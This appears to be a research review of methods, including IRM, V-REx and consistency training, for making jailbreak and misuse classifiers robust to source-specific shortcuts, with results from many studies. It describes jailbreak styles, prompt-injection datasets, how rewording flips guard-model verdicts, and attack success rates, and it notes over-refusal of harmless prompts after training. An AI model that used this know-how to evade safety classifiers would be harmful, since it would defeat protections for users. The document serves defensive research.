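In the film-genre experiment, the selection-bias shortcut was the length of the description. IRM apparently relied on length in the toxicity experiment, but it did so much less here. The relation between length and the label changed between sources in the film data but probably not in the comment data, which would explain the difference.

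Grunenwald and colleagues varied how much the shortcut's reliability differed between sources. IRM did better than pooled training even when the difference was small, and its accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. When there was no difference, IRM did no better than pooled training.

The largest gains depend partly on wrong labels that the researchers added deliberately. In the main experiments with label-generated shortcuts, they changed 20% of the training labels at random. The real content of a text could then predict only about 80% of the labels, no better than the shortcut did on average. In the runs they used to choose the penalty strength λ, pooled training scored 80.7% on news topics with clean labels, while IRM scored 73.3% at the λ they eventually chose. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, pooled training scored 30.9% and IRM, at the same λ, scored 80.5%. On the other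 two tasks, IRM led even with clean labels.

The confounding results are less certain. In the same runs, pooled training beat every IRM setting in all twelve combinations of task and label noise, leading the best one by about 1 to 3 points. Grunenwald and colleagues write that IRM always did better, and they don't explain why these figures conflict with their main results.

### Shortcuts that carry meaning

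Inserted words such as "moon" have nothing to do with whether a review is helpful. Role-play is a harder case for a misuse classifier because it carries meaning and often appears alongside real attacks. Grunenwald and colleagues ran two further experiments with shortcuts that, like role-play, carry meaning.

In one experiment, classifiers had to tell two professions apart, such as physician and nurse, from short biographies. In one training source, 99% of people had the gender more common in their profession. In the other, 80% did, and in the test set nobody did. The researchers also changed a quarter of the training labels. Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with pooled training to 78.8% with IRM.

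The gain was larger for similar professions. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar. This fits the earlier point that shortcuts are most useful when the stable feature is hard to detect. But for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

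The other experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. This pattern held for every inserted name in one source and 85% in the other. The table compares pooled training with IRM at λ = 100.

| Test reviews | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| With the actor who fits the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
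| With the actor who contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the names, but also less accurate on ordinary reviews. Across all three kinds of review, IRM scored 70.4% and pooled training scored 73.9%. Setting λ to 10 raised IRM's overall score to 74.5%, but most of the sensitivity to misleading names remained.

Even at λ = 100, the actors still affected the classifier's predictions. Adding Morgan Freeman to negative reviews lowered accuracy on them by 15 points, while adding Adam Sandler to positive reviews raised accuracy on those by 5. The penalty had left one shortcut partly in place and reversed the other. If the same thing happened in a misuse classifier, one jailbreak style might become weak evidence that a prompt is benign, which attackers could exploit.

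A λ that suits one dataset may also be far too high or too low for another. Grunenwald and colleagues used 100 in their main experiments and 1,000 for the biographies. In the film reviews, the λ that gave the highest overall accuracy was 10 when a tenth of reviews contained an inserted name, and between 25 and 50 when a quarter did. A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts a dataset contains, or how common they are, has little basis for choosing λ.

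### Smaller gains in more realistic conditions

These experiments all trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) instead trained whole networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*. They began with an artificial task and made it more realistic in steps. The table shows results on test examples that contradict the shortcut.

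| Text | Shortcut | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial strings of letters | An added letter | 0% | 100% |
| Real sentences | An added marker | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Real sentences | Wording of the second sentence | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Real sentences | Words shared by both sentences | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The last row gives F1 scores, which combine the share of each class that the model identifies with the share of its predictions that are correct. IRM's lead of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.9 across its own training runs.

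The gain shrank partly because the real sentences contained cues that predicted the label better than the shortcut did. A model trained without any added markers scored 89% on the same test sentences, while the marker agreed with the training labels only 80% of the time, so pooled training gained less by relying on it. In the letter task, by contrast, the researchers had added enough label noise to make the stable cue weaker than the shortcut. The wrong labels in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect.

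IRM's advantage for a misuse classifier may therefore depend on how easily the classifier can recognise harm. A linear probe with poor access to the meaning of a request may rely more on role-play as a cue than a large model that captures the meaning well.

The researchers also had to know the natural shortcuts in advance. In the sentence data, a negation in the second sentence often goes with a contradiction, so a model can guess the label without reading the first sentence. Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model on the second sentence alone, then mixed examples it got right and wrong to build two sources, one in which the shortcut worked 70% of the time and one in which it worked 90% of the time. A developer who knew a jailbreak shortcut this well could also balance the data directly.

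IRM trained on these sources did about as well as pooled training on one test that other researchers had built to expose the same kinds of shortcut, and worse on another. Dranker and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts in those tests differed from the ones their sources had exposed. IRM may therefore reduce a misuse classifier's reliance on role-play as it appears in the training campaigns, but not on new forms of it.

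IRM did best when the shortcut was strong, most examples contained it and the dataset was large. With natural shortcuts and less data, pooled training did better than IRM. Some IRM runs also collapsed into classifiers that did little better than guessing, even on the training data. This may be what happened when Adragna and colleagues hid comment length. A developer can detect such a collapse without data from a new source by checking accuracy on the training sources.

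### Choosing settings without seeing the test

The earlier results on Coloured MNIST suggest that whether IRM appears to work can depend on how researchers choose settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied this by comparing nine training methods on seven image datasets, with settings chosen in three ways: by accuracy on held-out data from the training sources, by leaving out one training source at a time, and by accuracy on data from the test source. The table shows accuracy on new sources for Coloured MNIST and averaged across all seven datasets.

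| How they chose settings | Coloured MNIST, pooled | Coloured MNIST, IRM | Average, pooled | Average, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leaving out one training source | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a large lead on Coloured MNIST only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the test source. Whichever way they chose settings, none of the other eight methods beat pooled training by more than one point on average. They credit pooled training's strong results to larger networks, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning. They also argue that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose its settings.

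By that standard, the toxicity result is optimistic. Adragna and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method, removed those that overfitted, and kept the one with the highest combined accuracy on the training distribution and the reversed test. The comparison was fair to pooled training because both methods were tuned this way, but the tuning used data that a developer would not have. Grunenwald and colleagues also used such data to choose λ.

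Accuracy on the training distribution is a poor substitute, as the earlier worked example showed. IRM scored below pooled training on that distribution in all nine of Grunenwald and colleagues' main comparisons. Dranker and colleagues did not tune on reversed data, and their gains on real text were small. The two studies also used different shortcuts and models, so tuning may explain only part of the difference in their results.

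Holding out one source at a time for validation is probably the best way to tune a misuse classifier, since it favours settings that work on an unfamiliar campaign. But if every known campaign uses long prompts, a classifier that relies on length will still score well. The validation data also need enough examples that contradict the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that tuning became unreliable when such examples were scarce, although it studied image classifiers and did not test IRM.

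### Later comparisons with pooled training

Later work has helped explain when pooled training fails, but has not shown that IRM is generally better. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied the effect of wrong labels on models large enough to memorise their training data. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, a shortcut matches the correct label 90% of the time and a stable cue always matches it. If all the labels are correct, a classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise 100 exceptions, while one that uses the stable cue has none to memorise.

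Now suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong. The classifier that uses the stable cue has to memorise 200 prompts. The one that uses the shortcut has to memorise 260, made up of 180 wrongly labelled prompts that fit the shortcut and 80 correctly labelled ones that don't. The stable cue's advantage has fallen from 100 prompts to 60. In general, it is

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η),

where n is the number of prompts, γ is how often the shortcut matches the correct label, and η is the share of wrong labels. Training tends to favour the solution with smaller weights, and memorising examples makes the weights larger. If the shortcut is simpler to learn than the stable cue, wrong labels can therefore tip the balance towards it.

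Qiao and Low found that IRM, V-REx and group DRO resist this effect, and that this resistance helped in some artificial tests. On real datasets, even with added label noise, the three methods had no clear advantage over pooled training. Qiao and Low suspect that shortcuts harm pooled training less in practice than in artificial tests.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tested a situation closer to misuse data, in which the source of a text helps to predict its label. They combined texts from two sources, made positive labels about four times as common in one as in the other, and reversed the pattern in the test data. They chose settings using validation data, not the reversed test data. The table shows worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of source and label.

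| Task | Pooled training | IRM | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 83% | 85% | 87% |
| Patient deaths from clinical notes | 37% | 40% | 47% |
| Hate speech | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Average | 57% | 59% | 65% |

Downsampling, which discards examples until positive labels are equally common in both sources, beat IRM on all three tasks, including hate speech, where IRM did no better than pooled training. The test may have been especially hard for IRM, which is sensitive to differences in the share of positive labels. Downsampling removes those differences and needs only the source and label of each text, which IRM also needs. It would not remove a shortcut such as role-play if the link between role-play and harm still differed between sources after balancing, so a developer might reasonably balance the labels first and then test whether IRM helps further.

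## Trials that treat each attack source as a separate domain

The most direct way to test whether invariant training helps a misuse classifier would be to train one with each red-team campaign or attack method as a separate domain, then evaluate it on a domain left out of training. A brief search found no published test of this kind for IRM, V-REx or group DRO on a jailbreak or harmful-request classifier, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from Fomin's tests of other remedies for source-specific cues in prompts, and from V-REx applied to attacks on image classifiers.

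### Seven fixes for prompt classifiers

Fomin tried seven ways to narrow the accuracy gap between familiar and unseen datasets. The table shows how each one changed average accuracy on the unseen datasets, in percentage points. The first six used the Llama-3.1-8B probe, which was 81.8% accurate without them. The last used Gemma-3-27B.

| Fix | What it does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Learns features that hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
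| Removing source directions | Deletes the 16 directions that best identify the datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Makes every dataset count equally | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the square root of size | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack category | Balances categories of attack instead of datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances harmful and benign prompts, per dataset or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
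| Zeroing shortcut features | Deletes 22 features that lost most of their weight without one dataset | +0.7 |

These changes are all small. Reading the activations at layer 27 instead of layer 31 raised accuracy by 0.5 points, more than domain-adversarial training did. The fixes were meant to close a gap that averaged 12.5 points on five datasets containing both labels.

The +0.4 for domain-adversarial training also averages over large changes on individual datasets. Accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, and fell by 9 on the password-extraction prompts. BIPIA supplies 15,000 of the 105,000 prompts, so its gain alone would add about 1.9 points to the average, and losses on the other datasets must have offset most of that. The gain on BIPIA may not mean that the probe got better at telling malicious prompts from benign ones. About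 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, and the standard threshold is far too high for it, so anything that makes the probe flag more prompts will raise accuracy there. Fomin found no setting that both improved the average and gave stable results from run to run, but does not claim that none exists.

The weighting schemes had little chance of removing shortcuts, because a template that marks harmful prompts within a dataset still does so when every prompt in that dataset counts for more. Weighting by size, for example, makes each of HarmBench's 400 prompts count 37.5 times as much as a BIPIA prompt. Fomin takes these results as a sign that reweighting methods in general won't close the gap. That may be right, but the seven fixes did not include group DRO, whose weights change during training.

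### Removing the directions that identify datasets

The most informative of the seven fixes made things worse. Fomin trained a linear classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, extracted 16 directions u₁, …, u₁₆ from its weights, and removed them from every activation h:

h′ = h − Σᵢ (uᵢ·h) uᵢ.

The misuse probe then took h′ as its input. Telling 17 datasets apart takes at most 16 independent contrasts, so the step that produced h′ should remove nearly everything the dataset classifier was using.

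Deleting the directions that identify a prompt's source dataset lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average over ten tries, so having fewer dimensions does not by itself explain the loss. Some of the source directions were also helping the probe classify prompts from datasets it had never seen. If the signs of a prompt's source were separate from the signs of harm, deleting them would have removed shortcuts and raised accuracy.

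The average again hides large gains and losses on individual datasets. On LLMail, a set of emails containing hidden instructions, accuracy rose by 21.4 points, from 71.4% to about 93%. On InjecAgent, where the hidden instructions are in the output of software tools, accuracy fell by 34.4 points, from 98.9% to about 65%. LLMail is nearly ten times larger, so the two changes together add about 1,800 correct verdicts. Since the overall average fell, the other 15 datasets must have lost about 3,600 correct verdicts between them.

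The probe may have learned to treat emails as safe, which would explain the LLMail result. The training data included 10,000 harmless Enron emails, and deleting the directions that mark a text as an email would remove that misleading cue. Accuracy on LLMail also rose by 9.9 points when Fomin removed the two other hidden-instruction datasets from training, so extra sources of the same type of attack can lower accuracy.

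Fomin takes the overall result as evidence that the source signal and the safety signal partly overlap, but notes that it doesn't prove a causal link. The 34-point loss on InjecAgent is weaker support for this than it appears. Every prompt in InjecAgent is malicious, so a probe that flagged all tool transcripts, harmful or not, would be 100% accurate on it. The same kind of probe caught 98.9% of these prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and 0% on Qwen-3.5-2B, as expected if each probe was reacting to the unusual format. In that case, the projection may have removed a shortcut that happened to give the right answer, and finding out whether it removed any real evidence of harm would require testing on harmless tool transcripts.

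### Why these results don't settle the case for IRM

The projection has the same limits as domain-adversarial training. It removes cues that reveal the source, which can include useful evidence such as a prompt's topic. It does not remove the unstable cues that IRM targets if they are equally common in every source.

Overlap could still cause problems for IRM. If a stable cue and an unstable one always appear together in the training prompts, no training method can identify the stable one. But IRM does not have to delete a whole direction when only part of it varies, so the projection's failure is weak evidence of how IRM would perform.

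Fomin's collection would not be a fair test of IRM or V-REx as it stands, because a classifier can score well on single-label datasets by recognising the source. Of the six mixed datasets, two are more than 90% malicious and another has only 546 prompts.

A fairer trial would first give every source suitable benign prompts. It would then compare pooled training, IRMv1 and V-REx on the same probe, and choose the penalty by holding out a second source from the training data. With 17 sources, this means training 17 × 16 = 272 probes for each setting. Fomin reports that a linear probe takes minutes to train, so most of the effort would go into collecting the prompts.

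### V-REx with image attacks as domains

In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) treated each type of attack on an image classifier as a separate domain. These attacks make a small change to an image's pixels so that the classifier gets the image wrong. Typically, an attack repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction raises the classifier's loss, shrinking the change if it exceeds a size limit. Attacks differ in how they measure the size of the change and in what exactly they try to increase.

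The researchers used two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). In the main comparison, both classifiers trained on unaltered images and three types of attack. One minimised the average loss over these four domains. The other started the same way and added the V-REx penalty once accuracy had levelled off. They decided when to stop training based only on attacks used in training, so the unseen attacks did not influence that choice.

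In the test, an image counted as correct only if the classifier got it right under every attack in a given set.

| Test | MNIST, average loss | MNIST, with V-REx | CIFAR10, average loss | CIFAR10, with V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| All domains used in training | 63.2% | 63.4% | 14.5% | 29.2% |
| All attacks, seen and unseen | 3.4% | 25.9% | 14.2% | 23.5% |

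The last row leaves out one attack on each dataset that was so strong that almost no classifier withstood it. The best classifier without V-REx scored 16.9% on CIFAR10. It was trained on a single type of attack, so training on several types without the penalty gave worse results.

On MNIST, V-REx improved accuracy against new attacks but gave almost no benefit against those used in training. Much of the gain came from a stronger version of one training attack, DeepFool. Under this stronger attack, accuracy was 7.1% without V-REx and 64.8% with it. Accuracy against a set of attacks can't exceed accuracy against the worst of them, so this attack alone kept the overall score without V-REx below 7.1%. The size of the improvement therefore depends a good deal on which attacks the researchers chose for the test.

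V-REx also helped when added to other defences, but usually by less. With a different set of training attacks, it raised accuracy on MNIST from 1.2% to 8.1%. Adding it to a method that picks the most damaging change at each step of the attack raised accuracy from 0.6% to 3.9% on MNIST and from 16.5% to 19.6% on CIFAR10.

Two further attacks on CIFAR10, one that recolours the image and one that warps it, are the closest parallel to a new jailbreak family because they work differently from anything in training. V-REx raised accuracy from 24.5% to 63.5% on recoloured images and from 4.0% to 31.8% on warped ones. Part of this improvement made up for a weak starting point, since the classifier trained on a single type of attack scored 50.5% and 12.1%, though both scores are well below those of V-REx.

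The penalty evens out performance partly by making the classifier worse at easy cases. On MNIST, it lowered performance by 9 points on unaltered images and by nearly 18 on one of the milder attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile where robustness is critical. A chatbot operator might disagree, because nearly all of the chatbot's traffic is harmless.

### Why the image result may not carry over to prompts

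In the image experiments, the researchers apply every attack to the same images, so the domains differ only in the attack and have the same subjects and label proportions. Prompt datasets also differ in topic, format, labelling rules and the share of harmful prompts. They are easier to tell apart, too. A classifier trained to recognise nine image attacks was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 89.1% for Fomin's dataset classifier on raw activations. Developers could copy the image design by applying each jailbreak family to the same list of harmful and benign requests, so that every source contains both labels and the same topics.

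Another difference is that image attacks change during training, because the program computes new ones against the classifier's current weights at each step. The classifier therefore can't simply memorise them. A large classifier might memorise a fixed set of jailbreaks, which would leave V-REx with nothing to penalise. Ibrahim and colleagues had worried that changing attacks might make training fail, since domain generalisation methods normally assume fixed domains. Training didn't fail in their experiments, but they did not test fixed attacks for comparison.

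Image attacks also have a size limit, and the results depend on it. On MNIST, the main classifier with V-REx was 70.1% accurate under a standard attack, but accuracy fell to 4.0% when the researchers raised the per-pixel limit from the usual 0.3 to 0.4. A jailbreak writer has no such limit and can change every word of a request.

The size limit also keeps the labels correct, because a slightly altered picture of a seven is still a seven. But a language model that rewrites a harmful request as a story may drop the harmful part, leaving a benign prompt with a harmful label. These errors raise the loss for that source, and V-REx would penalise the resulting difference in loss between sources even though no shortcut caused it.

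Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues trained whole networks, which can learn new features in response to the V-REx penalty, whereas a linear probe can only reweight features that the language model already computes. V-REx might therefore help more with full training, although full training would also make memorisation easier. Ibrahim and colleagues left IRM and group DRO to future work.

### One perturbation for each source

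Ordinary adversarial training calculates a separate change for every image. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a version called domain-wise adversarial training, which calculates one change for each source and adds it to every example in that source:

minimise Σₑ max Rₑ(Φ, δₑ) over Φ, where the maximum is over changes δₑ no larger than ε.

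Here Rₑ(Φ, δₑ) is the average loss in source e after adding δₑ to every input. This shared change can imitate a feature common to the whole source, such as a grassy background in animal photographs. For prompts, the equivalent might be a stock opening line, which shifts all the activations from one dataset in roughly the same direction.

The method is mathematically related to IRMv1. When ε is small, it roughly amounts to adding a penalty for each source, equal to ε times the size of the average gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Xin and colleagues show that the IRMv1 penalty is the square of a similar average, in which each example's gradient is multiplied by the example.

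That multiplication matters. For a linear probe with weights w, the average gradient in a source works out as

w × (average predicted chance of harm − actual share of harmful prompts).

In the earlier IRMv1 example, half the prompts in each source use role-play and half are harmful. A classifier that relies on role-play therefore predicts the right overall share of harm in both sources, so this penalty is zero, even though IRMv1 does penalise the classifier. This makes domain-wise adversarial training a poor substitute for IRM on linear probes, at least where this approximation holds. Deeper networks may behave differently because their gradients point in different directions for different inputs.

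Xin and colleagues tested whether the method makes classifiers rely less on backgrounds. They trained on photographs in which each object appeared against a background typical of its class, then tested on objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy was 71.9% with pooled training and 72.6% with their method. Because the experiment had only one training source, this small gain is not evidence on whether making separate changes for separate sources helps. They also report that the method beats pooled training on standard image benchmarks with several sources.

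### Training without any jailbreaks

A trial of IRM on attack sources should include a control classifier trained only on plain harmful requests and benign prompts. This classifier can't learn jailbreak-specific shortcuts because its training data contains no jailbreaks. If it does as well on new jailbreak families as a classifier trained with IRM, developers can avoid those shortcuts without an invariance penalty.

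Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this control in *AttentionSwitch*, using a system that makes a language model refuse more attacks, rather than a classifier. The system strengthens or weakens the output of 20% of the model's attention heads, by amounts that depend on the prompt. They trained it on 15 harmful and 15 benign prompts in each experiment, and changed only the harmful ones between experiments. The table gives averages over five language models. The attack column covers nine types of harmful prompt, including plain requests, and the last column shows how often the models refused harmless questions that contain alarming words.

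| Harmful training prompts | Attacks refused | Benign prompts answered | Alarming but harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| 5 plain, 5 human-written jailbreaks, 5 with optimised strings | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| 15 with optimised strings | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |

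When the defence was trained on plain requests alone, the models refused 96.1% of attacks from eight types not in its training data, compared with 68.8% without the defence. Training on human-written jailbreaks gave slightly better results on attacks and slightly worse results on benign prompts.

Adding a few jailbreaks to the training data sometimes made a model refuse fewer jailbreaks. DeepSeek, one of the five models, refused 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests, but 72.8% after training on the mixture that included five human-written jailbreaks. With so few training prompts, the result may depend on which ones the researchers picked.

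These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than it looks. Six of the eight unseen attacks add a machine-optimised string of text to a request, which leaves the request itself readable. The harmful training and test prompts also came from the same four benchmarks, and the ordinary benign prompts all came from Alpaca, so the test used new attack techniques on prompts from familiar sources. The language models had already had safety training, which may have included jailbreaks. When attackers could optimise their prompts against the defended models, the average refusal rate was 85.2%.

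Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector for models that read images as well as text, again without training on any jailbreaks. A linear classifier at each layer of the model, trained on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, estimates the chance that the input is unsafe. A small network then learns to reproduce the list of estimates that safe inputs typically generate. The detector flags a new input as abnormal if the network reproduces that input's estimates badly.

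The detector had an average AUC of about 0.9999 on five unseen attacks, for each of three models. But its safe inputs came from two sets of questions about images, GQA for training and SEED-Bench for testing. When the researchers took the safe test inputs from MM-Vet2 instead, average AUC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982, and the lowest AUC for a single attack was 0.891.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than those AUCs suggest. For LLaVA, the researchers set the detector to flag any input with a reconstruction error above 0.075, but harmless MM-Vet2 inputs averaged 0.107. Their average was also above the threshold on the other two models, so the detector would probably flag many harmless inputs. It may be responding partly to how much an input differs from the simple questions it trained on. *JailDAM* (2025) describes another detector for such models that trains without harmful examples.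 It starts from written safety guidelines and updates its stored descriptions of harm as it runs. This might help with new attacks but doesn't by itself prevent false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs.

Leaving jailbreaks out of the training data removes only the shortcuts that come from jailbreaks. Wang, Wei and colleagues also trained their probes without jailbreaks, using plain harmful and benign prompts, but the probes missed most of the plain harmful requests in two other datasets, possibly because they had learned to tell questions from commands. Liang and colleagues' training data have a similar weakness, since the unsafe inputs come from AdvBench, which is mostly commands, and the safe ones are questions. A control without jailbreaks therefore needs plain requests from several sources, with the same mix of questions and commands in the harmful and benign prompts.

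## Experiments that train on paired rewordings

IRM finds unreliable cues by comparing sources. Another approach compares individual texts. A developer takes a prompt x, produces a second version x′ with the same meaning, and penalises the classifier for scoring the two differently:

penalty = average of |score(x) − score(x′)| over all pairs.

Consistency training penalises the difference between a classifier's scores on two wordings of the same request. In the earlier worked example, role-play framing adds θ to a prompt's score and its absence subtracts θ, so the same request with and without role-play differs by 2θ. The penalty disappears only when θ is zero. This holds even if role-play agrees with the label 85% of the time in every source, a case in which IRM has nothing to penalise. Consistency training also works with a single source and doesn't require a record of where each prompt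 came from.

Training on paired rewordings requires someone to produce the rewordings and check that their meaning hasn't changed. The penalty is also zero for a classifier that gives every text the same score, so training needs something else to keep the scores accurate.

### Rewording the responses that guards judge

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) applied this idea to six guard models, which are misuse classifiers built from language models. The six were two sizes each of Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard scored the safety of the assistant's response, not the user's prompt, from 0 to 1. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41.

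A small language model wrote the responses, reworded them and discarded rewordings that it judged to have changed the meaning. A response counted as flipped if the guard scored at least one rewording on the other side of 0.5 from the original. Rewording made guards miss harm far more often than it caused false alarms. Depending on the guard, between 36% and 75% of responses scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below) flipped, compared with fewer than 1% of those scored as confidently safe (0.75 or above).

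The training loss pulls all versions of a response towards a shared target:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Here pᵢ is the safety score of version i, n is the number of versions and p̂ is the target. The target comes from the guard's own scores, so the method needs no human labels and depends heavily on how the target is chosen.

Suppose five versions of a harmful response score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The guard is right about the first three, but the mean is 0.55, so training on the mean pushes the guard to label all five "safe". The opposite error is rare because safe responses seldom flip, so averaging mostly moves scores upwards. Guards trained this way often had the lowest flip rates, but some no longer scored any response as confidently unsafe. Their accuracy also fell slightly on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels.

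Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target based on how the scores are spread. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, the target is low, for instance the 25th percentile (0.30 in the example). If a few score much lower, the target is high, for instance the 75th percentile. With this rule, the guards' flip rates fell by between 45% and 81%, averaging about 58%. Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, and by 1.6 percentage points on average.

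The 58% may overstate the improvement. Each guard's flip rate is an average over three groups of responses (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe), and the guard's own scores determine the groups. Training can therefore change the rate by moving responses between groups. In a separate experiment, the researchers rescaled ShieldGemma's scores without changing any verdicts, and its flip rate in the ambiguous group fell from 50% to 3%. Accuracy rose after consistency training, so the training did change verdicts, but regrouping could explain part of the 58%.

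The researchers also tested the guards on styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. The table shows flip rates before and after training.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe responses | Confidently safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
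| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

Flips among confidently unsafe responses fell for every guard, which is good evidence that the training carries over to new styles, but flips among confidently safe responses rose for three guards, including both versions of Llama Guard. An operator would see these as false alarms. One bad rewording is enough for a response to count as flipped, though, so the false-alarm rate for single texts is lower.

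Some of the errors may come from bad pairs. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs the filter accepted were close in meaning. Accepting only its most confident matches raised this to 92%, but the filter then found just 6.5% of the true matches. It should do better on deliberate rewordings, since most pairs in that test did not match. Even so, one published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is ordinary security advice. After training, Llama Guard's score for the advice fell from 0.90 to 0.44, changing its classification from safe to unsafe.

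Pinneri and Louizos designed their method for natural variation in wording, not for attacks. The jailbreak experiments train the assistant itself instead of a separate classifier.

### Training the assistant to ignore a disguise

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's refusal of a plain harmful request, then fine-tuned the model to give the same refusal when a jailbreak disguised the request. They also tried training the model to match its activations on the two prompts, over the closing text that the prompts share. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

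| | Before training | Matching responses | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Successful jailbreaks, WildGuard test set | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless jailbreak lookalikes answered | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Matching responses stopped most jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts that looked harmful. The training data probably explain much of this. Every pair contained a harmful request that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised, so the model could fit the data by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak, which is the role-play shortcut again. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts of this kind to the training data would reduce the problem. For a misuse classifier, the natural remedy is to put harmless requests in the same disguises and pair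 them with their plain versions.

Matching activations had a smaller effect on jailbreaks but left the model more willing to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Matching could in principle help a probe, because a probe should give two prompts similar scores if their activations are similar. Irpan and colleagues did not test this.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, also train the assistant to refuse a disguised request as it refuses the plain one. In their method, the assistant reads the disguised request and writes its own answer. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer. For each word, training reduces the gap

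log P(word | disguised request, assistant) − log P(word | plain request, frozen copy).

If the answer begins "Sure, here is how to", the gap is large because the frozen copy would have refused, so training makes those words less likely. The assistant keeps learning from its current mistakes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses a fixed set of refusals.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. Pre-written jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time against the original models. Fine-tuning on fixed refusals reduced this to at most 4%, and the new method reduced it to at most about 1%. The methods differed more when the researchers trained another language model to attack each defended model and gave it 40 attempts per request. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked.

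| Model | No defence | Fixed refusals | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The 0% for gpt-oss-20b with fixed refusals is not much of a success, because that training badly damaged the model. Its score on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, whereas the new method lowered it only to 88.4%. Despite the paper's title, the new method also weakened Qwen3-8B, whose maths score fell from 80.8% to 59.2%.

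All the pre-written jailbreaks in training and testing used role-play or an invented scenario, and the attacking model started from examples of the same kind. The results are therefore strong evidence of transfer to new harmful requests, but weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of jailbreak.

### When the consistent answer is wrong

A classifier can score both wordings of a request consistently and still be wrong. For example, if it misses a harmful request in plain form but flags the same request in role-play, training that uses the plain prompt's score as the target will teach it to miss both.

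Pinneri and Louizos's rule has a similar weakness. Suppose five versions of a harmful response have safety scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. The guard catches the first two, but because they are the outliers, the rule sets the target at the 75th percentile, 0.92. Training then pushes the guard to miss all five. In their experiments, the smaller ShieldGemma's flip rate fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, while its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%.

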